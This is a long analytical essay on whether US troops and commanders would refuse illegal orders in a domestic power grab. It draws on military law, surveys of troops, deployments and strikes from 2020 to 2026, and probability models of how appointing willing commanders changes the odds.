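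An illegal order is also especially hard to recognise when it comes from the president. Ghiotto (2025) considers an extreme example from Justice Sonia Sotomayor in 2024, in which a president orders a team of Navy commandos to kill a political rival. Ghiotto argues that even then, the president could cite a constitutional power or an act of Congress as authority, which would give the order a "gloss of lawfulness" that troops lack the tools to see through. Maurer suspects, from his own military service, that soldiers are least likely to question an order when it concerns a routine task and comes from someone who is both high-ranking and trusted. He knows of no study that has tested this. In *Reforming Military Obedience* (2026), Ellen Nohle cites psychological research suggesting that people tend to err towards obedience even when no law requires it, and she wants the law to protect more refusals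 to offset this.

### When troops may police Americans

The Posse Comitatus Act makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to use federal troops to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress has expressly allowed it. The Act generally bars these troops from enforcing curfews, investigating crimes and making arrests, according to the German Marshall Fund's *What Is the United States’ Insurrection Act?* It does not cover National Guard troops under a governor's command.

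The main exception is the Insurrection Act, which lets the president use troops at home in four situations:

- a state asks for help against an insurrection;
- rebellion or unlawful obstruction makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts;
- violence or conspiracy deprives people of constitutional rights, and the state cannot or will not protect them;
- violence or conspiracy obstructs federal law or impedes the course of justice.

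The president must also issue a proclamation ordering the insurgents to disperse.

The Act doesn't define insurrection, and its last condition, read literally, could cover two people who plot to block a single federal arrest. Braver and Desai (2026) argue in *Why the Insurrection Act’s Broadest Trigger Should Be Read Narrowly* that the drafting history implies much tighter limits. Goitein (2022), in *The Insurrection Act, Explained*, says the Act grants broad power but is "not a blank check". Even after a valid proclamation, troops enforcing the law under the Act must obey the law themselves, so shooting peaceful demonstrators remains a crime.

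The president is the first to decide whether the conditions hold. The Act repeatedly refers to what the president "considers" to be happening or necessary. In *Martin v. Mott* (1827), the Supreme Court ruled against a New York militiaman who had ignored a call to service during the War of 1812. It held that the president alone could decide whether the emergency existed, and that a subordinate could not second-guess that decision.

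Judges have recently been more willing to check such claims, but under a different, little-known statute on calling up the National Guard. The Supreme Court blocked President Trump's deployment of the Guard in Chicago in December 2025. In October 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that he had acted illegally when he took control of California's Guard in June 2025. According to the California governor's office in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump's Federalization of California National Guard Was Illegal* (2026), the judges deferred heavily to his view of the facts but still rejected the claim of a rebellion in Los Angeles as not even "a colorable assessment".

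Braver (2026), in *Deference, the Insurrection Act, and Statutory History*, agrees with the result but thinks the court deferred too much. According to EconoTimes' *Scholar Says Insurrection Act History Narrows Presidential Deference* (2026), he thinks judges should defer broadly under only one of the Insurrection Act's four conditions. If courts adopted his view, a president would find it harder to defend a false emergency in court. It would help the soldiers who receive the first orders less, because they would still have to act before a judge ruled. The Ninth Circuit's decision came sixteen months after the deployment, and in between, a panel of the same court ruled that the president could send the Guard to Portland. A sergeant could hardly have been expected to know whether the deployment was lawful.

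### Court rulings, pardons and contempt

A court ruling can turn a doubtful order into a clearly illegal one. Soldiers who know a judge has forbidden an operation can't easily say they thought it was lawful. The ruling is also public, so each commander knows the others have seen it. The National Assembly's vote in Seoul suggests that this shared knowledge may matter more than the change in the order's legal status.

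But rulings are often narrow, and a higher court can suspend them. A ruling against a deployment under one statute does not forbid a later deployment under another. Braver notes that some lawyers called the Chicago decision a pyrrhic victory because the president could still invoke the Insurrection Act.

The president can also change the incentives by offering pardons. A pardon can remove punishment for any federal crime, including offences tried by court-martial and violations of the Posse Comitatus Act. A president cannot pardon a crime before someone commits it, but can promise beforehand to pardon it later. A soldier who obeys a plainly illegal order may then feel safe from federal prosecutors, while one who refuses can expect no pardon until there is a new president. A presidential pardon does not cover state murder charges, although federal officers can claim immunity from state prosecution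 for acts that federal law authorised.

The president also cannot pardon civil contempt, because it is meant to make someone comply with a court order, not to punish a past offence. A judge can fine or jail the person until they comply. Officials named in a court order therefore have a reason to obey it even if the president has promised to protect them.

Civil contempt is a weak check on a power grab. Someone must first obtain a court order and show that an official is defying it. The US marshals who would make the arrest belong to the Justice Department, which the president controls, so fines and frozen bank accounts may be more realistic than jail. Judges are also much more likely to pursue a cabinet secretary or a general than the soldiers at a checkpoint. Contempt would probably do nothing in a crisis that ends overnight, though it could make senior officials hesitate in one that lasts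 months.

### Four orders, from clear to unclear

**Firing on peaceful protesters.** The law is clearest here. Even Jason Smith of the National War College, who argues strongly for obedience in *The Dangerous Appeal of Military Insubordination* (2025), says such an order would be illegal. But a president is unlikely to phrase it so plainly. Troops might hear that the crowd is armed, or receive a vague instruction to restore order. A reluctant commander can also use vague wording. The Orders Project suggests that an officer told to shoot protesters in the legs could instead tell subordinates to "demonstrate firmness within the limits of the law".

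**Seizing ballots.** Federal law makes it a crime for a member of the armed forces to interfere "in any manner" with an election officer's duties, and a separate law bans troops from polling places except to repel armed enemies. Breaking either law carries up to five years in prison. Taking ballots from officials who are counting them would almost certainly break the first law, but soldiers have to know that it exists. A president could also describe the seizure as protecting evidence of fraud. Even specialists may be unsure what troops can lawfully do during elections. Smith, for example, lists monitoring polling stations among "otherwise lawful actions". He may have meant some harmless kind of help, but a lieutenant could assume that sending armed troops to polling stations is lawful too.

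**Guarding a federal building during protests.** Troops would almost certainly have to obey this order. Protecting government property is an ordinary military task and isn't a crime. Even if a court later found the deployment illegal, the order wouldn't have been manifestly illegal when the troops received it. It could still help a power grab, for example by freeing federal agents to make arrests elsewhere.

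**Detaining people under a contested emergency proclamation.** The legality of such an order depends on whether the proclamation is valid, which soldiers cannot check. An arrest by federal troops would normally violate the Posse Comitatus Act, but it may be legal under a valid Insurrection Act proclamation. In *Obedience to Civilian Authority Is Dangerous Too* (2025), the philosopher Graham Parsons makes this point about South Korea's martial law decree. The decree didn't meet all the legal requirements, but ordinary soldiers could not have known that on the night, and the army had no time for a legal review. The target can make such an order easier to judge. Soldiers told to detain a senator on the way to a vote have much more reason for suspicion than soldiers told to detain people blocking a road.

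The law therefore supports refusal most strongly when an order is blatantly illegal, and a forecaster should ask whether a power grab would need any such orders. As an invented example, suppose that 90% of officers would refuse an order they recognised as illegal. If 95% would recognise an order to fire on a peaceful crowd as illegal, about 86% would refuse it. If only 30% would recognise a proclamation as invalid, 27% would refuse to make arrests under it. Surveys can measure officers' general willingness to refuse illegal orders, but that is weak evidence of how many would refuse a particular order that comes with a legal justification.

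### When an order is lawful but harms democracy

Some of the orders most useful to an aspiring autocrat may be lawful. *The Discipline of Refusal* (Shulkitas, 2026) observes that officers have a clear rule for manifestly unlawful orders but no comparable rule for lawful orders of this kind. Army doctrine tells soldiers to disobey an "unlawful or immoral order", but a court-martial would not accept immorality as a defence, so an officer who refused a lawful order as immoral could go to prison.

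Schake (2025), in *Avoiding Praetorianism in Civil-Military Relations*, writes that the country needs "nothing" from its military in a political crisis. She thinks that almost nobody in uniform is qualified to judge which lawful orders corrode democracy, and that officers who tried would become the arbiters between elected leaders. In her view, an officer who receives a lawful order should obey it or resign, and if the order is harmful, Congress and the courts should make it unlawful.

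Under Schake's rule, an inert military would still deploy to a city if the president lawfully ordered it to, even if its presence helped one side. A military that followed her advice perfectly would not obstruct a leader who took power through a series of lawful steps.

Parsons objects that her position would have required South Korean soldiers to continue their assault on the National Assembly, because the order was not patently illegal. He argues that soldiers must sometimes refuse to attack their own political system even when the law doesn't clearly forbid it. He says they should refuse passively and accept the punishment, so that refusal doesn't turn into a coup. Smith replies that Egyptian and Thai officers also said they were protecting their countries when they overthrew elected governments. He adds that deliberate delay, one option Parsons suggests, is itself a punishable offence.

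In a fast-moving crisis, Smith's and Parsons's positions are closer than they appear. In *Military Neutrality Is Fidelity* (2025), Smith considers American soldiers ordered into the Capitol. He says they should prevent violence, keep legislators able to meet, ask for written clarification, and ask a court to rule if they are told to obstruct Congress. In Seoul, those steps would probably have taken the two and a half hours that lawmakers needed to vote. Smith and Parsons would disagree in a slower crisis, in which government lawyers had time to reply that the order was legal.

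Joshua Braver takes a middle position in *The Military Officer's Oath to Disobey Lawful but Unethical Orders* (2026). He would limit disobedience to orders that are "illegal or manifestly unethical", and would have officers report their refusal at once and risk punishment. He did six months of fieldwork at a military college, where he studied an influential view that the oath to the Constitution can justify rejecting a lawful but unethical order. Some officers may therefore refuse more orders than the law requires, though his fieldwork cannot show how many would do so under pressure.

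Carrie Lee, a scholar of civil-military relations, doubts that the military's existing professional ethic can settle which orders officers must refuse. In *The Soldier in the Illiberal State is a Professional Dead End* (2025), she writes that the ethic requires officers to obey lawful orders, even when these violate professional ethics, and also to defend the Constitution. These duties conflict when elected leaders dismantle democracy by lawful means, and she sees "few easy answers". She would reserve outright disobedience for unlawful orders, but wants senior officers to decide on their red lines in advance and to consider resigning publicly.

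The outcome depends on what officers believe and what they expect of one another, so a forecaster doesn't have to decide whether Schake or Parsons is right. A commander told to fire on a peaceful crowd can be fairly confident that other commanders would also refuse. If the order is lawful on its face, some of them may agree with Schake and others with Parsons, and the president benefits if the commander doesn't know which.

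## Comparing what US troops say with what they have done

Military law requires troops to refuse an order only when it is blatantly illegal, so a forecaster needs to know how US troops would respond to such an order. Surveys suggest that most of them know about this duty, but it is much less clear how many would act on it. Their conduct since 2020 doesn't settle the question, because nearly every order that has become public was at least arguably lawful.

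### What 818 troops told researchers

The most direct evidence is a survey of 818 active-duty troops by the Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The lab ran it from 13 to 30 June 2025, just after President Trump had sent soldiers to Los Angeles. Two of the researchers, Charli Carpenter and Geraldine Santoso, reported the results in *4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders* (The Conversation, 2025).

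The researchers asked troops to describe unlawful orders in their own words. Only 9% said they would "obey any order", another 9% didn't know, and 2% had no comment. About a quarter wrote of a duty to disobey orders that were obviously wrong, criminal or unconstitutional, and 8% mentioned immoral orders. Just over 40% gave specific examples. The most common was harming civilians, at 26%, and others included torturing prisoners and harming American troops. A few answers were openly political, such as one from a respondent who would refuse to help with deportations.

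UMass Amherst (2025) summarised the result as 80% of troops understanding their moral and legal duty. That 80% seems to include everyone except those who said they would obey any order, didn't know or had no comment. It measures how many troops could say something sensible about unlawful orders, not how many would refuse one.

Much smaller shares of troops say they would refuse particular acts. The fullest breakdown comes second-hand from OpenVoiceNews' *U.S. Troops Navigate Duty Amid Illegal Orders* (2025), but it is consistent with Carpenter and Santoso's own statement that between a third and a half of troops would refuse to commit atrocities such as torture, killing civilians or a nuclear attack on a city.

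| Act | Troops who called it obviously unlawful |
|---|---|
| Shooting unarmed civilians | 45% |
| Starving a civilian population | 43% |
| Detaining people in inhumane conditions | 38% |
| Torturing prisoners | 37% |
| Firebombing a city | 35% |
| Detaining people indefinitely | 35% |
| Deporting people by force to a third country | 34% |
| Deporting people without due process | 27% |

The survey probably understates how many American troops would recognise an order to shoot unarmed civilians as plainly illegal. Taken literally, it puts the share below half, but the troops apparently picked acts from a list, and someone who picked only two had not agreed to carry out the others.

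The researchers also tested whether thinking about the law changed the answers. When troops were first asked whether they would obey an order to drop a nuclear bomb on a civilian city, 69% said they would. Among those who had already answered a question about the duty to disobey, 56% said so. Reminding troops that shooting civilians violates international law raised their willingness to disobey by 8 percentage points. Legal advice or public warnings early in a crisis might therefore increase refusal, at least for a while.

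The same lab got an even lower figure for obedience in a survey with the polling firm YouGov that month. According to UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans’ Support of President’s Sole Authority*, 44% of 750 veterans and serving troops said they would comply with an order to take part in the nuclear bombing of a city, 42% said they would refuse, and 14% chose "other", often because their decision would depend on the circumstances. The veterans in the sample and the "other" option may explain much of the difference. But estimates of obedience to nearly the same hypothetical order ranged from 44% to 69% within a few weeks, so forecasters shouldn't treat any of these percentages as precise.

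Carpenter and Santoso don't explain in their article how they recruited the 818 troops or whether they weighted the answers to match the whole force. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 3.4 points, but a sample of volunteers could be much further off. They also give no separate results for officers, who matter most if enlisted troops rarely expect to judge an order themselves. The table includes no acts that a power grab would especially need, such as detaining legislators or seizing ballots.

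In a column quoted in UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*, Carpenter herself wrote that whether the troops would actually disobey "when push comes to shove" is "a murkier question".

### Other surveys, and the gap between words and conduct

Senior officers may be more willing to disobey than the law allows. *What Do Future U.S. Generals Think About Dissent, Disobedience, and Resignation*, published by Just Security, reports a survey of lieutenant colonels, colonels and their naval equivalents at the war colleges, which prepare officers for the highest ranks. Just over 87% believed that top officers can, in some circumstances, disobey a lawful order from civilians that is immoral or unwise. This is encouraging for anyone who relies on refusal, but the officers were judging what a general may do, mostly with decisions about war in mind, rather than predicting what they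 would do themselves if a president gave them a direct order.

Newer polls add only a little. For the German Marshall Fund's *Survey* of October 2026, Carrie Lee and Loren Voss asked 2,800 Americans, half of them veterans, about unlawful orders. 76% thought it appropriate for a senior military leader to refuse an order they knew was unlawful, so an officer who did so could expect considerable public support. But the respondents did not necessarily trust the military to follow the law when it deploys at home.

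*Plurality of active-duty service members oppose Iran war* (Responsible Statecraft, 2026) reports a smaller poll, in which 48% of 156 serving members opposed using the military in that year's war with Iran and only about a third supported it. A clear majority disapproved of both Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The sample is tiny, and a progressive veterans' group commissioned the poll. But if the poll is even roughly right, the armed forces fought a war that many of their members opposed, and there was no wave of open refusal, although members can oppose a war without thinking it illegal.

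Nobody seems to have compared what soldiers say about illegal orders with what the same soldiers then do, and an experiment to test this would be hard to run ethically. Experiments on civilians suggest that people badly overestimate their own defiance. In *To Defy or Not to Defy* (2012), Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange had an experimenter ask Dutch students to recruit their friends for a plainly unethical study, and 77% obeyed. When the researchers described the situation to a separate group, fewer than 4% predicted that they would obey.

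Two older studies of nurses are closer to the military case, because nurses also work in a hierarchy with written rules. In 1966, Charles Hofling and colleagues had an unknown doctor telephone nurses on duty and order twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. Ten of twelve nurses who only read about the situation said they would not give the drug, but 21 of the 22 who received the call were about to give it when the researchers stopped them. In 1977, Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the experiment with a drug the nurses knew and let them talk to colleagues. Only 2 of 18 were ready to give it.

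The 1977 result is a reason not to discount the troops' answers too heavily, because nurses mostly refused when they could see that the order was wrong and could check with one another. A brigade staff with a lawyer and several hours to think is in a similar position, but a platoon that receives a vague order at night is more like the nurses in 1966.

### How senior leaders resisted in 2020 and 2021

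American conduct since 2020 falls into five episodes.

| Episode | The order | Its legality | Who resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protests, June 2020 | Trump wanted active-duty troops in Washington but gave no final order | Arguably lawful under the Insurrection Act | The defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| Election dispute, 2020–21 | A draft order to seize voting machines, never signed | Almost certainly illegal | Military leaders, in public statements |
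| City deployments from June 2025 | Protect federal staff and buildings, patrol streets | Disputed, with several rulings against | A few officers objected |
| Boat strikes from September 2025 | Kill suspected drug smugglers at sea | Illegal in most experts' view | A command's senior lawyer, reportedly |
| Election, November 2026 | No known order to interfere | Armed troops at the polls would have been illegal | Nobody had an order to refuse |

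In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Trump wanted to invoke the Insurrection Act and deploy thousands of active-duty troops in Washington. Defense Secretary Mark Esper and General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued against it. Esper wrote in his memoir that Trump asked whether soldiers could shoot protesters in the legs, but Trump denies this. Esper brought in several thousand National Guard members instead and moved active-duty units to bases outside the city, partly to placate the president. He then publicly opposed invoking the Act. Trump did not invoke it, and he dismissed Esper after losing the November election.

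Esper and Milley talked the president out of giving an order that they might have had to obey, which is different from refusing one. Advisers can dissuade a president only while they have access and the president is still undecided.

Military leaders were firmer about the election. Milley had already told Congress in writing that the courts and Congress, not the military, must resolve election disputes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military has no plans to send troops to the polls* (2026). In December 2020, after a former national security adviser suggested using troops to rerun the vote in several states, the army's civilian and military heads announced that the military had no role in determining the outcome. Trump's allies drafted an order directing the defense secretary to seize voting machines, but Trump didn't sign it. He has since said he regrets not using the Guard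 to seize ballot boxes, according to the German Marshall Fund.

A military that is determined to stay out of politics may also be slow to protect Congress. The officers who refused to help Trump keep power were not ready to act against the mob that tried to keep him in office on 6 January 2021. The D.C. National Guard reached the Capitol more than three hours after the chief of the Capitol Police asked for help. Investigators disagree about the causes, but Pentagon leaders had restricted the Guard's role beforehand, partly because they feared a repeat of June 2020, when the Guard was deployed during protests in Washington.

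### Soldiers in American cities

In June 2025, Trump took control of part of California's National Guard against the governor's wishes. He sent 4,000 Guard members and 700 Marines to Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids, The War Horse reported. They guarded federal buildings and accompanied immigration agents. In August he sent the Guard to Washington, and in the autumn he ordered it to Portland and Chicago.

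The administration relied mainly on a statute that lets a president call up the Guard when there is a rebellion or when regular forces cannot execute federal law. Its lawyers argued that judges should defer heavily to the president's view of the facts. They also said that troops protecting federal staff and property were not enforcing the law, so the deployments did not violate the Posse Comitatus Act. The states replied that there was no rebellion, that the police could cope, and that soldiers were doing police work.

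Trial judges mostly agreed with the states. In September 2025, Judge Charles Breyer found that troops in Los Angeles had violated the Posse Comitatus Act by setting up security perimeters and traffic blockades and controlling crowds. An appeals court suspended his order. In November, a Trump-appointed judge blocked the Portland deployment. After the Supreme Court ruled against Trump over the Chicago deployment in December, he announced that the Guard would leave all three cities.

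In Washington, where the president commands the Guard, a judge ruled against the deployment in November 2025, but an appeals court let it continue. Nearly 2,500 Guard members were still in the city when their top general appeared before Congress in 2026, according to Raw Story's *National Guard general sends Trump a message on possible orders*. In August, AP's *Sen. Slotkin presses Hegseth, Caine to commit to keeping U.S. military out* (2026) mentioned a $1.4 billion extension until 2029.

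Few soldiers openly refused to take part. Guard officers told The New York Times in July 2025 that superiors had moved at least one company commander and one battalion commander to unrelated work after those commanders objected to the Los Angeles mission. Major General Scott Sherman, who commanded the troops there, testified that he had objected to a plan to use them in an immigration operation in a city park. A Border Patrol chief then questioned his loyalty, and the operation later went ahead with Guard support. In Illinois, two Guard members who were running for office said on television that they would refuse to deploy against their neighbours, but the courts kept the Guard off Chicago's streets.

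The two commanders' reassignment matters most for a forecast. They objected early and privately, and the mission continued without them, much as the Chinese army's did after General Xu refused his orders. The orders in Los Angeles were far milder than those Xu refused, so other officers may have seen less reason to object. *A Year Later* (Angeloni and Tremitiere, 2026) highlights a report warning that using troops to police American streets leads to escalation and disillusionment. Disillusioned soldiers might be more willing to refuse the next order, or they might leave the military.

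### The boat strikes and Admiral Holsey

The strikes on alleged drug boats are a harder test because the orders were to kill. They began in the Caribbean in September 2025 and later spread to the Pacific. The administration told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels, which it had designated as terrorist organisations. The Justice Department wrote a classified opinion that the strikes were lawful. On this view, the boats were military targets because drug money paid for the cartels' violence. Critics reply that smuggling is a crime, not an armed attack, so the crews were civilians and killing them was murder.

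There is no public record of anyone in the chain of command openly refusing to carry out a strike. NBC News reported that the senior lawyer at Southern Command, the headquarters for military operations in Latin America, had advised before the strikes began that they could be illegal, and that more senior officials overruled him. The Pentagon disputed this. In October, Admiral Alvin Holsey, the command's head, announced that he would retire in December, about two years early. Unnamed officials told reporters that he had raised concerns about the strikes, but the Pentagon denied this and he gave no reason in his announcement. The strikes continued after his deputy took over.

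If Holsey did leave over the strikes, his departure shows why resignation is a poor substitute for refusal. He didn't say why he left, so other officers couldn't tell whether he had judged the orders illegal, fallen out with Hegseth or just decided to retire. A hesitant subordinate therefore had no reason to expect support.

The first strike, on 2 September, came closest to a test of a blatantly illegal order. Two men survived and were clinging to the wreckage when a second strike killed them. The Pentagon's manual on the law of war gives an order to fire on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order. The experts that Just Security published condemned the killing of shipwrecked survivors. The White House said that Admiral Frank Bradley had ordered the second strike lawfully, to make sure the boat was destroyed, and Hegseth denied ordering that there be no survivors. Members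 of Congress who watched the video disagreed, largely along party lines, about whether the men were still a threat.

So either the people involved obeyed a manifestly unlawful order or they believed a justification that most outside experts reject. Either possibility should worry anyone who relies on refusal. But the case involved a small special operations team attacking foreigners whom the government had called terrorists, and soldiers told to fire on a crowd in Ohio would probably be more reluctant. Other troops will have noticed that the team obeyed. The ACLU's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2026) found that about four in five registered voters polled in December 2025 had heard at least a little about the second strike.

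### The lawmakers' video

On 18 November 2025, six Democratic members of Congress who had served in the military or the intelligence agencies released a video telling troops, "You can refuse illegal orders." Asia Times reported that Trump called this "seditious behavior, punishable by death". One of the six, Senator Elissa Slotkin, said serving troops had told her they worried they could be held liable for operations such as the boat strikes. The administration's defenders objected that the lawmakers couldn't name an illegal order and were encouraging troops to second-guess lawful ones.

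The administration then tried to punish the lawmakers. Senator Mark Kelly was the most vulnerable because he is a retired navy captain and military law still applies to retirees. In January 2026, Hegseth censured him and began proceedings to reduce his retired rank and pension, but a federal judge blocked this in February. That month, a grand jury in Washington declined to indict the lawmakers.

The video probably had two opposite effects on troops. If the Massachusetts experiment is a guide, reminding people of the duty to disobey makes them more willing to do so. But the response to the video showed serving officers that even a senator could face punishment for restating the law. The public was also divided. *Americans are more sympathetic to Democratic lawmakers than to Trump* (Montgomery, 2025) reported that 46% approved of the lawmakers' message and 39% disapproved, though only 26% approved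 of Trump's response. Those results might somewhat reassure an officer guessing what colleagues think, but they aren't evidence that everyone would side with someone who refused.

### Troops and the November 2026 election

For months before the midterm elections, many people feared that Trump would send soldiers to polling places. *Election experts see few legal options for Trump to meddle* (News From The States, 2026) reports that he had said he would "do anything necessary" to ensure honest elections and had declined to rule out using the National Guard. Nathaniel Rakich surveyed 37 election experts for the news site Votebeat, and 27 thought it at least somewhat likely that the government would deploy military forces or law enforcement at or near polling places.

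General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote to Slotkin in August that the military had "no plans" to send federal troops to polling places or to seize ballots and voting machines. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, he added that he had received no unlawful order about the election and didn't expect one. Hegseth had called a question about seizing ballots a "gotcha hypothetical", but said he would not do anything illegal. Neither man ruled out following an order that government lawyers describe as lawful.

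Huseman (2026) wrote in *After months of anxiety over Trump administration's tactics, voting runs smoothly* that "nothing extraordinary happened" on Election Day. Some Guard members were probably on duty. Klippenstein (2026), in *National Guard Mobilizes for Election*, cited unnamed military sources describing a mission in all fifty states, mainly to help with cybersecurity but also to observe drop boxes and polling places. The Guard has helped with elections before. In 2020, soldiers in civilian clothes filled in for absent poll workers (Votebeat, 2026).

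There is no sign that anyone ordered troops to interfere on Election Day, so the quiet day is not evidence that they refused. Trump may have expected the military to refuse, but he may instead never have intended to use troops, or the courts may have deterred him. *Voting Experts Feared “Chaos” on Election Day. So Far, It Hasn't Materialized* (Fifield and Elkind, 2026) reported that judges had already thwarted most of the administration's plans to gain more control over elections.

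### Leaving instead of refusing

Many troops who dislike their orders look for a way out of the military. During the Los Angeles deployment, the GI Rights Hotline, which advises troops about discharge, received about 50 calls on one Sunday, compared with 200 to 250 in a normal month. According to The War Horse, many callers didn't want to point a gun at American citizens, but most were frightened and hoped to get out without attracting attention. By the start of July, calls had largely returned to normal.

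The 2026 war with Iran led to a larger rise. One of the groups behind the hotline took on more than 80 new clients in March, almost twice as many as in an average year, according to NPR's *There's growing disquiet in the military. The Iran war made it worse*. Most callers asked about becoming conscientious objectors, whom the military releases from combat or service because they oppose all war. But 80 people are only about one in 16,000 of the active force, and people who inquire may not apply. The Army received 74 applications in 2005, the most in any year since 2001. The Pentagon denies having any problem keeping troops.

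Conscientious objection doesn't suit most people who object to a domestic mission, because opposing one deployment isn't enough to qualify. It is also expensive. Joy Metzler, an Air Force officer who became an objector in 2025, owes more than $150,000 for her education. But commanders must immediately take applicants off the duties they object to, and counsellors told NPR that some people had avoided deployment by filing a short statement days beforehand. In a domestic crisis, this could give a few soldiers a legal alternative to outright refusal, though their commanders would usually send someone else.

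Future refusal can also become less likely when soldiers who would refuse leave the military. Suppose that 200 of the 600 soldiers in a battalion would refuse to fire on protesters. If 60 of them leave in disgust and recruits who would obey take their places, the share who would refuse falls from 33% to 23%. A shift like this may already be happening slowly. Kevin Wallsten, a political scientist, surveyed 400 veterans in 2025 and told The War Horse that conservatives were now extremely likely to recommend enlisting and liberals extremely unlikely to. He called the survey unscientific. Conservative soldiers may also be just as ready as liberal ones to refuse an illegal order.

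### How much to learn from compliance

The deployments and the boat strikes don't show that American troops will do whatever a president tells them, because most of those orders were of debatable legality, not blatantly illegal. *Trump has put the military in an impossible situation*, a Deccan Herald column by an Iraq veteran, gives the example of a soldier who would never shoot a prisoner but might bomb a house that may contain insurgents, as might almost any colleague.

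Some invented numbers show how much difference this makes. Suppose a forecaster is 80% confident that most officers would refuse a blatantly illegal order. Call these officers "principled". The forecaster then sees officers obey an order that is only arguably illegal. Principled officers would obey it 95% of the time and others 99% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the forecaster's confidence should fall only slightly:

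0.80 × 0.95 / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.99) ≈ 79%.

If the order had been blatantly illegal, principled officers might have obeyed it 20% of the time and others 80% of the time. The forecaster's confidence would then fall to 50%. The second strike on the boat survivors falls somewhere between the two cases. If there is an even chance that the people involved saw the order as blatantly illegal, confidence should fall to about 72%. It should fall by less if a small special operations team is weak evidence about the rest of the force.

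A forecaster shouldn't repeat the first calculation for each of the more than 20 boat strikes that had taken place by December 2025. They all relied on the same legal opinion, so obedience in the later strikes adds very little evidence to obedience in the first. The record also omits quiet refusals, because nobody counts them. Troops in the Massachusetts survey said they might ask questions, create diversions or become "violently ill".

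The same record is much stronger evidence of how troops respond to orders whose legality is arguable. For more than a year, American troops carried out operations that judges or most legal experts considered illegal, and the few known objections stopped none of them. Court rulings did end some of the city deployments. A power grab carried out mainly through orders with a plausible legal justification would probably meet little refusal. The main evidence against this is the resistance of 2020, but Esper and Milley have left, and Trump has since dismissed many senior officers.

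## Allowing for replaced commanders and chosen units

A president can dismiss commanders and choose who receives an order, so the average soldier's attitude, which surveys try to measure, is the wrong basis for a forecast. A power grab can succeed in an army where almost everyone would refuse, provided that enough willing people hold the right posts. Knowing who is willing also matters, because a power grab can fail even when half the army would obey if nobody can tell which soldiers those are.

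### Why the average misleads

Suppose that ten commanders each control enough troops to carry out an illegal order, and that each would refuse with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.8¹⁰, so the chance that at least one complies is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

A president who could keep asking commanders would probably find one who would comply, even though four in five would refuse. But on these numbers, the president would get between three and four refusals on average, and any commander who refused could go public. On Singh's theory, one public refusal may be enough to change what all the others do.

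A larger operation would need several commanders at once. If it needs any three of the ten, the chance that enough of them comply falls to 32%. If it needs three particular commanders, such as those with troops near the capital, the chance is 0.2³, or 0.8%.

Real officers don't decide independently, because they attend the same staff colleges, hear the same legal advice and watch one another. Suppose that in half of all crises, military lawyers quickly tell all ten commanders that the order is illegal, and each then refuses with probability 0.95. In the other half, no clear advice arrives, and each refuses with probability 0.65. The average probability of refusal is still 0.8, but the chance of finding enough willing commanders changes. The last column gives the extreme case, in which all ten always make the same choice.

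| What the plan needs | Independent choices | Partly shared choices | Identical choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the ten | 89% | 69% | 20% |
| Any three of the ten | 32% | 37% | 20% |
| Three particular commanders | 0.8% | 2% | 20% |

Correlation between commanders' decisions makes it harder to find even one who is willing, because when one refuses, the others probably will too. But it helps a plan that needs three particular commanders, because if one is willing, the others are more likely to be. A forecaster who assumes independence will therefore overestimate the danger from plots that need only one willing commander and underestimate the danger from plans that depend on a few key posts.

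Appointments can change these chances far more than they change the average. Suppose the president fills the three key posts with officers who each have only a 30% chance of refusing. Average refusal among the ten falls from 80% to 65%, and a survey of the whole force would not detect the change. But if the three decide independently, the chance that all of them comply rises from 0.8% to 34%.

This assumes that the president can tell who would obey. Suppose the president screens for something only loosely related to obedience, so that 90% of willing officers pass and 60% of those who would refuse also pass. Of the officers who pass, 73% would still refuse, and the chance that all three comply is about 2%. So a forecaster needs to know both what the president selects for and how many officers are replaced.

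### How commanders get and lose their posts

The president and the defense secretary can remove a commander from a post almost at will. In peacetime they cannot simply expel an officer from the armed forces. But a three- or four-star officer who loses a post and isn't given another soon drops to a lower rank, so most retire.

Filling the vacancy is slower, because the Senate must confirm every promotion to general or admiral and every appointment to a three- or four-star post. Boards of senior officers choose the candidates for one and two stars. Most higher posts have no such board, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Secret vetting and blocked promotions* (2026). For those posts, the leaders of each service typically put forward two or three candidates, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs comments, and the defense secretary picks one.

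So Defense Secretary Hegseth can choose who fills the top posts, but lower down he can at most veto candidates. The veto is less powerful than it looks. In 2026 he removed nine officers from a Navy list of 31 future one-star admirals. Suppose that 25 of the 31 would have refused an illegal order, and that all nine he removed were among them. Then 16 of the remaining 22 would still refuse, so the share would fall only from 81% to 73%. Deciding which of the 22 gets a command that matters in a domestic crisis could have a much larger effect.

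The defense secretary may not have the legal power to remove generals and admirals from promotion lists. Just Security's *Can the Secretary of Defense Remove Admirals from a Promotion List?*, by a former Navy personnel lawyer, explains that Congress gave the president the power to remove names. A 1982 executive order delegated that power to the defense secretary only for ranks below general and admiral. Removed officers could sue, but courts often defer to the military on personnel decisions.

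Senate confirmation also has gaps. Federal law normally requires the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to have held one of a few top posts, but the president can waive this. Trump did so for Dan Caine, a retired three-star general, and the Senate confirmed him in April 2025. An acting appointment can avoid a new vote. According to the Washington Examiner's *Hegseth’s transformation of the Pentagon continues apace*, General Christopher LaNeve was Hegseth's senior military assistant before he became the Army's vice chief. When Hegseth forced out the Army's chief in April 2026, LaNeve took over as acting chief.

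Military lawyers matter because they can give many commanders the same warning at once. Each service's top uniformed lawyer is its judge advocate general, and federal law bars Pentagon officials from interfering with that lawyer's independent advice. In February 2025 Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, while the Navy's post was vacant. He had called military lawyers "roadblocks" (Cook 2026, *Hegseth fires top military planner*).

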